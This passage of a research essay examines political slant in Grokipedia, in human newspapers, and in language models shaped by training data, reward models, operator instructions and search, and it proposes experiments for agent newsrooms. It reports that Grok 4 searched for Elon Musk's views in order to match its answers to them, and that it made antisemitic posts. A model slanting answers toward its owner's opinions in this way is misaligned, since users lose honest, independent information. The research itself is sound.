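| Vlahos and colleagues | Bias for or against a politician | Less neutral, and kinder to the economic right |
| Hadad and colleagues | Praise and conflict in opening sections | Broadly similar |
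| Koch and Posztos | Which side a sentence's author seems to support | Republicans further right, Democrats unchanged on average |

**Differences that come from the reference point.** Whether Grokipedia leans left or right depends on what it is compared with. The outlets it cites are mostly left of the middle of the rating scale, but they are to the right of the outlets Wikipedia cites. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) gives only the comparison with Wikipedia in its headline, and its text adds that the two encyclopedias lean similarly overall.

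Outlet ratings also matter. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), an earlier version of the source study, found the strongest rightward shifts in articles on religion, history, languages and business. The published version, also based on 17,790 pairs, lists religion, history, and literature and art. It describes its outlet ratings as based on who shares each outlet on social media, and the lists may differ because the ratings changed. I trust the results for religion and history, which appear on both lists, more than the others.

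A source's reliability is separate from its slant. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cites more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. An unreliable source can lean either way, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the results about slant.

The measured difference between the two encyclopedias depends partly on which text is sampled. Eibl and colleagues found that the texts grow less similar further down the page, so a study of opening sections will tend to find smaller differences. A study of popular pages will also understate the differences because, according to Hadad and colleagues, Grok more often leaves those pages unchanged. They found that it more often rewrites pages with many references or recent editing disputes, so a sample of much-edited pages contains more rewriting than the pages that most people read.

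The mix of politicians has an even clearer effect. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared each biography's lean with a standard ideology score, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The difference between the encyclopedias was roughly

$$\text{shift}=0.067+0.227\times\text{ideology}$$

The shift is zero at an ideology of about −0.30. Biographies of politicians to the left of that point moved left on average, and the rest moved right. With the same encyclopedia and the same measure, a sample of very liberal Democrats would suggest that Grokipedia leans left of Wikipedia, a sample of moderate Democrats would show almost no difference, and a sample of Republicans would show a large shift to the right.

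Lean rises about twice as steeply with ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, which Koch and Posztos describe as stretching the political spectrum. Article length does not explain the difference, because the ratio stayed close to two among the pairs of articles most similar in length. They also looked for favoritism by Elon Musk, who owns xAI. The biographies of 27 Republicans whose races received money from his political action committee shifted by 0.172, while those of 31 Republicans in comparable races shifted by 0.156. The difference is not significant, though a sample this small could miss a modest one.

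Koch and Posztos found that the most liberal politicians' biographies moved left, while Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia treats socially liberal politicians less kindly. Both results could be true because the studies used different methods. Suppose Grokipedia adds several sentences about a senator's support for abortion rights and describes those views as out of step with voters. The added positions could lead a classifier to label the author liberal, while a model asked about fairness could rate the same passage as biased against the senator. The samples also differ, as one is American and the other covers many countries.

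It is also unclear how much of what the classifiers detect is slant. In one example from Koch and Posztos, Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. The phrase is arguably slanted, because "pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself, but it also accurately describes DeWine's record. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing a position.

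The newspaper classifier may mistake topic for slant. It labeled one Grokipedia sentence left-leaning that only reports the number of children and adults killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School and the calls for federal action that followed. If this happens often, the finding that most pages on both encyclopedias lean left could partly reflect the pages' subjects. Comparing two articles on gun control reduces the problem, but the one that spends more space on shootings will still score further left.

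The four model raters differed greatly in strictness. Claude rated 25 percent of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent neutral. All four rated a larger share of Wikipedia's articles neutral than of Grokipedia's, including Grok, which was judging text from its own model family. The gap was 19.5 percentage points in Claude's ratings but only 4.4 in Grok's. This is decent evidence that Grokipedia is the less neutral of the two by the prompt's definition, but it gives very little indication of how large the difference is.

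Vlahos and colleagues tested part of the prompt's influence by removing its definition of neutrality, which they had based on Wikipedia's policy. On a sample of 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. The four raters agreed with one another much less, all giving the same rating to only 34 percent of Wikipedia articles and 14 percent of Grokipedia articles. Claude's strictness explains most of this disagreement, though machine text may also be harder to rate. The other three usually answered "neutral", while Claude gave that answer for 35 percent of Wikipedia articles and 15 percent of Grokipedia articles. These figures don't show whether Claude sees bias that the others miss or reports bias that is not there. The study had no human ratings for comparison, and a few hundred hand-labeled articles from each encyclopedia would help considerably in answering that question.

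## How economists separate the causes of slant in human news

Even a valid slant score does not explain why an outlet leans. A newspaper may lean right to please conservative readers, because its owner or reporters are conservative, or because a government is pressing it to. The cause determines what would change the slant. If a paper leans right to please its readers, for example, a new owner will probably make little difference. All the evidence in this section comes from human news, mostly American newspapers and cable television.

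### Slant that comes from readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and quotes a gloomy economist. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes a cheerful stock strategist. The first article leaves out the old rate and the second leaves out the new one, but neither contains anything false.

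In their model, a newspaper receives data $d$, adds slant $s$ and prints $n=d+s$. A reader who believes $b$ gets this much satisfaction from the paper:

$$U=\bar u-\chi s^2-\phi\,(n-b)^2-P$$

Here $\bar u$ is the value of having news at all and $P$ is the price. The weight $\chi$ is how much the reader dislikes slanting, and $\phi$ is how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts $b$. If all readers believe $b$, the most profitable report is a weighted average of belief and data:

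$$n=\frac{\phi}{\chi+\phi}\,b+\frac{\chi}{\chi+\phi}\,d$$

When readers want only information, $\phi$ is zero and the paper prints the data unchanged.

Competition does not remove this kind of slant. If readers agree with one another, a second newspaper prints the same slanted news and only the price falls. If they disagree, competition makes the slant worse. For example, if readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1, the data are 0, and the weights $\chi$ and $\phi$ are equal, a monopoly that serves everyone prints 0. Two rivals slant toward beliefs of −1.5 and +1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's, and print −0.75 and +0.75. They move apart because similar papers have to undercut each other's prices. Free websites do not compete on price, so this last result may not apply to them.

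Readers can also cause slant when they want only the truth, according to a theory that Gentzkow and Shapiro published in 2006. Readers cannot check most stories, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports sound plausible. Imagine a reader who is 80 percent sure that a policing policy worked and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent paper always gets the answer right, while an incompetent one guesses. If the paper reports that the policy failed, the reader's confidence that it is competent falls from 50 percent to

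$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.5}\approx 29\%.$$

If a paper reports success, confidence rises to 62 percent, so a paper that cares about its reputation is tempted to report success even when its reporters found failure.

Competition reduces this kind of slant, because readers can compare reports and catch an outlet that distorts its findings. But as Panova points out, many people get their news from a single outlet, and they never compare reports.

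### Slant that comes from the people who make the news

In David Baron's 2006 theory, journalists want influence and better jobs later, so they accept lower pay in exchange for freedom to slant their stories. Skeptical readers pay less for the paper, but the owner may still earn more because wages are lower. A rival that supervised its journalists more closely would have to pay them more, so competition does not eliminate slant and can even increase it. AI agents draw no salary, so this bargain has no direct counterpart in an agent newsroom.

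In a theory published the same year, Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat attribute slant to governments, which can bribe or threaten outlets to keep bad news quiet. Competition makes this harder because the government has to silence every outlet, and the last one holding out would have the story to itself.

Competition thus has opposite effects depending on the cause of the slant, so the number of rivals an outlet has is a poor guide to its accuracy. In a survey of research on press competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro note that falsehoods can last a long time in competitive markets, and that some people consider the BBC especially informative even though it is insulated from ordinary market competition.

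The theories are easier to tell apart by what slant should vary with:

| If slant comes from | It should vary with | A journalist who changes outlet should |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | The politics of the area the outlet serves | Adopt the new outlet's slant |
| Owners | Who owns the outlet | Adopt the new outlet's slant |
| Governments | Which party is in power | Adopt the new outlet's slant |
| Journalists | Who writes the article | Keep the old slant |

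Economists can measure journalists' influence on slant by following them as they move between outlets, but this method cannot separate the influence of readers from that of owners. Comparing newspapers in different towns can separate those two influences, but journalists may share the politics of the town they live in, which makes their own influence hard to isolate.

### Readers against owners

Gentzkow and Shapiro used their phrase-based scores of American newspapers to compare readers with owners. In their model, household $i$ in zip code $z$ gets this value from reading newspaper $n$:

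$$u_{izn}=\bar u_{zn}-\gamma\,(y_n-\text{ideal}_z)^2+\varepsilon_{izn},\qquad \text{ideal}_z=\alpha+\beta r_z$$

The paper's slant is $y_n$, and $\text{ideal}_z$ is the slant that residents of the zip code like best, which depends on how Republican the zip code is ($r_z$). $\gamma$ is how much they dislike a mismatch between the two. $\bar u_{zn}$ covers everything else that attracts residents to the paper, such as its sports pages, and $\varepsilon_{izn}$ is the household's own taste. A household reads the paper if the total is at least zero.

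The newspaper's slant then follows a second equation:

$$y_n=\rho_0+\rho_1\,\text{ideal}_n+\mu_g$$

Here $\text{ideal}_n$ is the slant that would win the paper the most readers, $\rho_1$ is how strongly the paper responds to it, and $\mu_g$ is the influence of owner $g$. The constant $\rho_0$ is a tilt common to all papers. If owners cared only about profit, $\rho_0$ and $\mu_g$ would be zero and $\rho_1$ would be 1.

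Gentzkow and Shapiro examined the sales of 290 newspapers by zip code to find out whether readers care about slant. They measured each zip code's politics by the share of its campaign donations that went to Republicans. Within the same metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican zip codes, and left-leaning papers in Democratic ones. A paper's general popularity cannot explain this, because the comparison is between zip codes in the same market. They estimate that a paper one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18 percent of its circulation. But the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the loss could be anywhere from nothing to about 38 percent.

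Newspapers' response to their readers is clearer. Across 429 papers, slant was 0.015 further to the right, or a little over a third of a standard deviation, for each extra 10 percentage points of the local vote that went to George W. Bush. Readers' politics explained about 20 percent of the variation in slant, while owners explained about 4 percent, which was not statistically significant.

Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that noise accounts for 63 percent of the variation in these scores. If that is right, the 20 percent that readers explain is more than half of the remaining variation.

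A conservative newspaper might also make its town more conservative, which would produce the same correlation. To address this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how a place votes but which newspapers are unlikely to affect. The part of local politics that church attendance predicts had almost the same relationship with slant, although the estimate was about four times less precise.

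A newspaper's slant has a correlation of 0.29 with the average slant of other papers under the same owner. But chains often buy papers in the same region. Adjusting for local votes and state reduced the correlation to 0.09, which was no longer significant. This adjustment is possible because some owners have papers in different regions. The New York Times Company, for example, also owned papers in Florida and South Carolina. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

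These results concern slant across all topics, but an owner may still interfere in coverage of issues where money is at stake. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study that found newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favorably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. An index of a thousand phrases would barely detect slant limited to one issue. The same problem would arise with an agent newsroom whose operator cared about a single bill.

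### Governments and local reporters

Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked for signs of political pressure. Given the same local vote, papers in states with Republican governors were slightly further left than others, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error rules out a rightward shift of more than an eighth of a standard deviation. This is good evidence against government capture of American newspapers in 2005, though they warn that it may not extend to countries with a less free press, and mention Silvio Berlusconi's influence over Italian media.

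Their case against journalists as a major cause is weaker. They treat the estimated 18 percent loss as a loss of profit. Reporters' and editors' salaries come to roughly 10 percent of a typical paper's variable profit. If local reporters disagreed with readers by one standard deviation, reporters willing to write what readers want would have to cost 180 percent more before keeping the local ones was profitable. That seems unlikely, since journalists move around the country a lot. But the calculation depends on the 18 percent figure, which is very imprecise.

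Stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus offer a more direct test. Their writers usually live in Washington, so if slant came from where journalists live, these stories should have a similar slant whichever paper they appear in. Instead, their slant followed the politics of each paper's local readers about as closely as the paper's other coverage did. But many papers have no Washington bureau, which limits how much the test can detect.

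Comparing newspapers would not reveal a slant that every newsroom in the country shared. Gentzkow and Shapiro could look for one because their model estimates the most profitable slant for each paper. The average paper scored 0.473, while the most profitable scores averaged 0.460, which is slightly further left. Whatever journalists believed, their papers were not far to the left of the most profitable slant. This comparison is also useful for agent newsrooms, since outlets that share an underlying model may share its tilt. But the most profitable slant isn't necessarily neutral, so the test doesn't measure distance from a political center.

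### Cable channels and local newspapers

Cause and effect are harder to separate in television, because conservative areas watch more Fox News and Fox News may also make its viewers more conservative. In 2017, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used channel numbers to separate the two effects. Fox News might be on channel 25 in one town and channel 60 in another, and people tend to watch channels with lower numbers more. Once a study adjusts for differences in geography, population and cable systems, the channel number should not depend on local politics. If places where Fox News has a lower number vote more Republican, the extra viewing is the likely reason.

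Martin and Yurukoglu found that higher exposure to Fox News raised Republican vote shares. They also built a model of viewers and channels to estimate how far viewers' tastes drive polarization in cable news. In *Do Journalists Drive Media Slant?*, Srinivasan (2021) lists their study as support for the theory that slant follows the audience. But the effect on votes complicates that theory. If a channel can change its viewers' politics, it partly creates the demand it later satisfies, and a correlation between slant and audience may reflect influence in both directions.

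The effect also reaches other outlets. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2020) used the same channel numbers to study 718 local newspapers. They scored the beginnings of 15.1 million articles from 2005 to 2008 by comparing their phrases with those in congressional speeches. Where channel position raised Fox News viewing by one standard deviation, newspapers' slant moved half a standard deviation to the right, about a quarter of the difference between Fox News and MSNBC. As a check, the researchers confirmed that channel position did not predict newspapers' slant before Fox News existed.

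There are several ways this could have happened, and Widmer and colleagues tested three:

- **Copying.** Newspapers may have saved money by reusing Fox News material. But articles about local schools, hospitals and government offices moved right as well, and Fox News does not cover those.
- **Competition.** Newspapers may have been trying to win back readers they had lost to Fox News. The researchers found no effect on newspapers' circulation.
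- **Persuasion.** Fox News may have changed the politics of the area. Newspapers moved several years after the channel arrived, around the time that voters did, and they moved further in counties where voting changed more.

Persuasion fits the evidence best, and the researchers think newspapers mainly followed their readers. They say they cannot cleanly separate this from journalists, editors and owners changing their own minds. The scores also cover only the first 80 words of each article, so they do not show whether the slant extended to quotations further down.

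Human newspapers are harder to use as a baseline because agent-produced news could influence their slant. If a widely read agent newsroom changed its readers' politics and local papers shifted their slant to match, the gap in slant between the newsroom and the papers would shrink even if the agents' articles stayed the same.

### Following journalists from one outlet to another

A newspaper's slant can match its readers' politics even if its journalists write differently from one another. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (October 2026 version) examines how much individual journalists matter by following bylines from newspaper to newspaper. Boxell and colleagues collected articles that 279 American newspapers published from 2013 to 2018. Counting a co-written article once for each author, they had 9,005,189 articles by 33,571 journalists. Their classifier, trained on articles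 that politicians had tweeted, scored each one from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

They model slant as a bargain between the journalist and the outlet. In slightly simplified notation, the average slant of journalist $i$ at outlet $j$ is

$$x_{ij}=w\,\delta_i+(1-w)(\delta_j+\xi_{ij})$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the slant the journalist would choose alone, and $\delta_j$ is the outlet's usual preference. The term $\xi_{ij}$ allows for unusual jobs, such as a liberal columnist's place at a conservative paper. The journalist's share of the decision is $w$. If $w$ were zero, journalists who moved would, on average, write with the slant their new outlet usually prefers.

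The main test used journalists who wrote at least five articles in a row for one newspaper and then at least five in a row for another. For each move, the researchers compared the change in the journalist's slant with the gap between the two newspapers' average slants, calculated without that journalist's articles. Journalists showed no significant drift toward the new paper before they moved. Their slant shifted by about 77 percent of the gap with their first article at the new paper, then stayed roughly level. Moves to the left and to the right gave similar results. The margin of error excludes both 0 and 100 percent, so journalists adapted to the new outlet, but not completely.

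The New York Times averaged 0.26 on this scale and the Wall Street Journal 0.44. A journalist who scored 0.26 at the Times and made a typical adjustment would score about $0.26+0.77\times0.18\approx0.40$ at the Journal.

The 77 percent figure is evidence that journalists have some influence, but it does not measure how much, so it does not imply that outlets have 77 percent of the influence and journalists the other 23. Suppose journalists have 40 percent of the influence ($w=0.4$) and two outlets' own preferences are 0.30 apart. The outlets' preferences then contribute $0.6\times0.30=0.18$ to the gap between their averages. If the typical journalist at the more right-leaning outlet is also 0.135 further right than the typical journalist at the other, the difference in staff adds $0.4\times0.135=0.054$, making the full gap 0.234. A journalist who moves between the outlets closes 0.18 of it,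 or 77 percent. If the two staffs had the same politics, the journalist would close the whole gap, even though $w$ would still be 0.4.

### How much journalists explain

Boxell and colleagues estimated the journalists' share of the variation in several ways:

| Method | What it explains | Journalists' share |
|---|---|---|
| A separate effect for each journalist and outlet, all journalists | Slant of articles | 16% |
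| The same, only journalists who moved | Slant of articles | 8% |
| Comparison of each mover's change with the gap between outlets | Average slant of outlets | 14% |
| Model of which jobs journalists accept | Slant of articles | 10% |

The first two estimates are reliable only if journalists do not choose jobs for their unusual terms. They probably do, since a conservative reporter will be happier on a desk that wants conservative stories. The researchers therefore treat these two results as descriptive. The estimate for outlets allows such choices if, for each pair of newspapers, they affect the old and new jobs equally on average. A reporter might leave an unusually conservative desk at the Times for an equally unusual one at the Journal, for example. If journalists made unusual choices only when moving to a new job, the estimate would be wrong. (Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines*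 (2025) gives nearly 16 percent for the outlet figure, which the October 2026 version replaces with 14.)

The last method models the choices directly. It estimates that $w$ is 0.40 and that journalists explain about 10 percent of the variation in article slant. That share includes the effect of journalists accepting jobs that suit them. Noise makes it look small, as it does with newspapers' phrase scores. About half of the variation in this model comes from differences between individual articles that neither the journalist nor the outlet explains, so journalists account for roughly a fifth of the rest.

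In the model, replacing journalists would have little effect on slant. Republican journalists' preferred slant is only 0.10 to the right of Democratic journalists', whereas the most liberal and most conservative groups of outlets are 0.71 apart. If the workforce were made up equally of Democrats, Republicans and people registered with neither party, average slant would move 0.04 standard deviations to the right. Replacing an entirely Democratic workforce with an entirely Republican one would move it 0.21, or 0.29 if conservative outlets could grow as a result. The simulations keep outlets' own preferences fixed, but those might change if every journalist in the country were replaced.

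### What counts as the journalist and what counts as the outlet

The researchers assume that journalists' preferences stay the same when they move and that all journalists care equally about slant. They also assume that bylines with the same name belong to one person, so two journalists who share a name could be mistaken for one who moved.

They caution that journalists may take their contacts, subject expertise and writing style to a new job along with their political preferences. A reporter who covers gun violence at two newspapers may use similar language at both because of the subject, and the model would count that similarity as the reporter's own slant.

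Some evidence does point to politics. Boxell and colleagues matched about a third of the journalists to voter registration records, and registered Republicans wrote further to the right than others even after adjusting for their outlets. This doesn't rule out other causes, because Republicans may also choose different subjects. To test separately whether changes of topic explained the 77 percent shift, the researchers gave each article the average score of its topic. The shift almost disappeared, so journalists who moved were mostly writing differently about similar topics. But this test covers only what changed when they moved, so it doesn't show whether style and subject explain the part of their slant that stayed the same.

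The outlet's share also combines the influence of readers, owners, editors, advertisers and colleagues. If a reporter becomes more liberal because their colleagues are liberal, the study attributes the change to the outlet. The true influence of journalists as a group may therefore be larger than 10 percent.

A smaller study found almost the opposite of the 77 percent result. Srinivasan followed 1,091 journalists who had written for more than one of eight news sites, including the New York Times, USA Today and Fox News. On average, their slant did not change with the outlet. But most of the moves were between sites with similar scores, only 0.01 to 0.03 apart on a scale where the Times and Fox News differ by about 0.1. The sample also included anyone with articles at several sites, even if they had not changed jobs. If some of those articles were syndicated, the same text would have appeared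 at two outlets with the same slant. Boxell and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring several consecutive articles at each newspaper.

Srinivasan also found large differences between groups of journalists. The least experienced quarter responded strongly to the outlet, while the rest did not. Those who covered politics or wrote opinion pieces adapted almost completely, but those who covered policy areas such as health or education showed essentially no response. Editors can recognize slant more easily in a story about an election than in one about a hospital, which may be why they have more control over slant in political coverage.

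## Testing how much slant comes from the model's training

Economists have to wait for a journalist to change jobs before they can separate the journalist's influence from the outlet's. Researchers studying AI agents can run the same language model under two charters at the same time, and any differences between its articles then come from the charters. If they run two models under one charter, the differences come mainly from how the developers trained the models.

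None of the studies below ran this experiment in a working agent newsroom. They examined training data, the systems that score answers during post-training, chatbots' answers, and texts that models wrote on request.

### The mix of training text

An imbalance in the training text could slant a model's output. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the datasets used to train three families of open models. They chose these families because they share no training data. Two language models together labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

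| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

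The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test the labeling method found 75 percent of right-leaning news articles but only 59 percent of left-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues also measured how strongly the documents and the models supported eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. A model's stances correlated with those in its training data at 0.88 on average. But the stances in the pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96, so each model's stances would probably match another model's data almost as well. The result is consistent with training text shaping a model's politics, but a correlation across eight policies doesn't establish the cause. Training otherwise identical models on different mixes of text would show whether the text changes their politics.

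The tilt in OLMo 3 was already present after pretraining, and post-training did not change its direction. Rozado likewise found that base models' policy recommendations leaned left, though generally less than those of chat models. An earlier study, by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, found that base models were further right and shifted left after fine-tuning. The studies differ on where models start, but in all three, post-training moved them left or strengthened an existing lean.

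### What post-training rewards

Developers often use a reward model in post-training. This is a program that has learned from ratings to give each answer a score. In the standard theory, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out, training on the scores changes the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as follows:

$$P_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

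Here $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is how strongly the score affects training. Suppose a pretrained model is four times as likely to write "estate tax" as "death tax", and the reward model scores "estate tax" 0.5 higher. With $\beta=2$, the ratio rises from 4 to $4e\approx 10.9$. If the two phrases had equal scores, the ratio would stay at 4, because post-training multiplies the ratio learned in pretraining rather than replacing it.

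Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using datasets from which they had removed the little political content they found. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs, and if it wrote the left-leaning statements better, a reward model with no political preference would also score them higher.

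*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a different pattern when it compared seven reward models with 60 demographic groups on survey questions. The models best matched the opinions of less-educated people from the American South, and matched those of people at the political extremes relatively poorly. Surveys usually offer moderate answers, whereas Fulay and colleagues' pairs did not, which may explain part of the difference.

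The same ratings can also produce different reward models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on top of Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, with identical data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma versions gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers traced the difference to pretraining. This shows that a developer can't remove a pretrained tendency just by using the same raters as everyone else, although the preferences in this study are not politically left or right.

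The best evidence that post-training can cause a political tilt comes from an experiment. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from 89 separately scored criteria:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{89} w_k\,c_k(x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is the answer's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. One criterion measured conservative argument and another liberal argument. The researchers raised the first weight and lowered the second by the same amount, selected the highest-scoring candidate answer to each question, and trained the model on those answers. They kept the questions, the candidates and the other weights the same.

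All three trained models moved right as the conservative weight rose, even on topics left out of training. The shifts were about as large as the differences among existing models. Increasing the reward for helpfulness, a goal unrelated to politics, moved some models left, so a developer could tilt a model without intending to.

An operator can make the same mistake by training a rented model further on its own material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* describes training GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, and left-leaning answers moved it left. Training on 62 practical business questions had a similar effect. Putting five examples in the prompt moved the model in the same direction, but less. A startup news site that trained a model on its own business coverage could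 change how the model writes about crime.

### Safety training and cautious wording

Developers also train models to avoid harmful answers, which may encourage noncommittal wording. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this as one reason so many of the partisan summaries they requested came out as "center". They did not test the explanation, and their results give some reason to doubt it. Qwen 3, a small open model, produced recognizably left-leaning summaries 12 percent of the time and right-leaning ones 7 percent of the time, far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen seems unlikely to have had so much more safety training than Claude, and may just be worse at following the instruction.

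Caution could still create slant if a model hedges more about one side's issues than the other's. Comparing a model before and after safety training would measure this directly, but usually only the developer has both versions.

### Grok and its owner's orders

xAI has repeatedly changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which makes it possible to compare an owner's orders with training. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using the instructions that xAI had in place on different dates in 2025. By July 11, changes to the instructions had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

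The reporters also tested a business version without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so much of the public chatbot's slant at that time came from its instructions. But the leftward movement on social issues shows that an owner can't count on a short instruction to shift answers on every topic in the same direction.

An owner's orders can also take effect through training. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI told its human raters to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". If their ratings changed the model, removing the instructions would not undo the change, so a test that swaps only instructions would attribute this part of the owner's influence to the model.

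The Decoder reports that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question, although this was not in its official instructions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that xAI built it, and had looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match them. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Musk's views had affected the answers through a combination of training and web search.

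Published instructions are sometimes incomplete. Willison found that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was missing from the company's published history of instructions. The Decoder (2025) reports that two months earlier, xAI had attributed Grok's statements about violence against white South Africans to an "unauthorized modification". *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to detect ideological changes to instructions. In one test, the researchers rewrote Grok 4's published instructions to favor a conservative Christian worldview, and the results suggested that the method also works on long, realistic instructions.

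Changes between model versions are harder to explain. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used the same conversations about abortion to test Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the opening question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34 percent of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can test Grok 3 further because it is no longer available.

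### Several models under several charters

Koch and Posztos could not tell whether other models would write politicians' biographies the way Grok does. Answering such a question requires giving several models the same task. For each news event, the researcher saves a source packet of the documents an agent will work from. Every model then writes about every event under every charter, and blinded raters score the articles.

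In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is more conservative:

| | Neutral charter | Conservative charter | Effect of the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Effect of the model (B minus A) | 0.06 | 0.02 | |

The average model effect is $(0.06+0.02)/2=0.04$ and the average charter effect is $(0.20+0.16)/2=0.18$. The conservative charter moves model A 0.04 further than it moves model B, so the effect of a charter depends somewhat on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

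We can use the same numbers to imitate studies of journalists who change outlets. Suppose model A works at the neutral outlet and model B at the conservative one, which puts the outlets 0.22 apart. If model A moves to the conservative outlet, its score rises from 0.40 to 0.60, closing $0.20/0.22=91$ percent of the gap. If model B moves to the neutral outlet instead, its score falls by 0.16, closing only $0.16/0.22=73$ percent.

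The percentage also depends on which model each outlet started with. If model B had worked at the neutral outlet and model A at the conservative one, the gap would have been only $0.60-0.46=0.14$. Model A would have closed 143 percent of that gap by switching outlets, even though the models and charters were the same. The four scores in the table are therefore more informative than the percentage, and a researcher studying agents can measure all four.

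Small model effects require many events. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores, averaged over both charters, varies across events with a standard deviation of 0.20. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.04 at the 5 percent significance level, the researcher needs about

$$\left(\frac{2.8\times0.20}{0.04}\right)^2=196$$

events. With the same variation, a charter effect of 0.18 would need only about 10. A pilot study could therefore find that charters matter and miss a real difference between models. Two models are also too few to support conclusions about models in general, however many events they cover.

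Kennedy and colleagues' experiment with summaries is close to this design, since every model received the same articles and instructions. When the five commercial models had to write centrist summaries, the rater labeled 92 to 97 percent of each model's output "center". The models differed mainly in how much they responded to partisan instructions, an interaction between model and instructions that a test under a neutral charter alone would not have detected.

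### Adding sources as a third factor

Giving every model the same source packet removes any slant that comes from a model's own searches, and a study of voting advice suggests that this slant could be large. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes the study, in which Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

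Search therefore affected whether Grok gave an answer. It is less clear that the sources determined which party it chose, because Grok also wrote the search queries. To separate searching from writing, a researcher can let each model collect its own packet for an event, save both packets, and then have each model write from each one. Under the neutral charter, the invented scores might be:

| | Packet that A collected | Packet that B collected |
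|---|---|---|
| Model A writes | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Model B writes | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Changing the packet moves the score by 0.04, and changing the writer moves it by 0.02. These add up to the 0.06 difference between the models, so two-thirds of the difference comes from what they retrieved. An operator who wants to reduce it should therefore start with the search tools.

Charters can affect searches too, so a full version of the experiment would have four packets per event, one for each combination of model and charter. Each combination would write an article from all four packets, for 16 articles per event before repeats. Researchers could also add hand-balanced packets to learn how each model handles sources it would not have chosen.

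### Where the comparison with journalists holds

Journalists and models both bring habits to an outlet and adapt partly to its rules, so the same table of workers and outlets describes both. Habits are easier to separate from rules in an experiment with models, because a researcher can assign any model to any charter, whereas journalists choose their jobs. Outside the experiment, the two are harder to separate, because a conservative operator may choose a model that already writes the way the operator likes.

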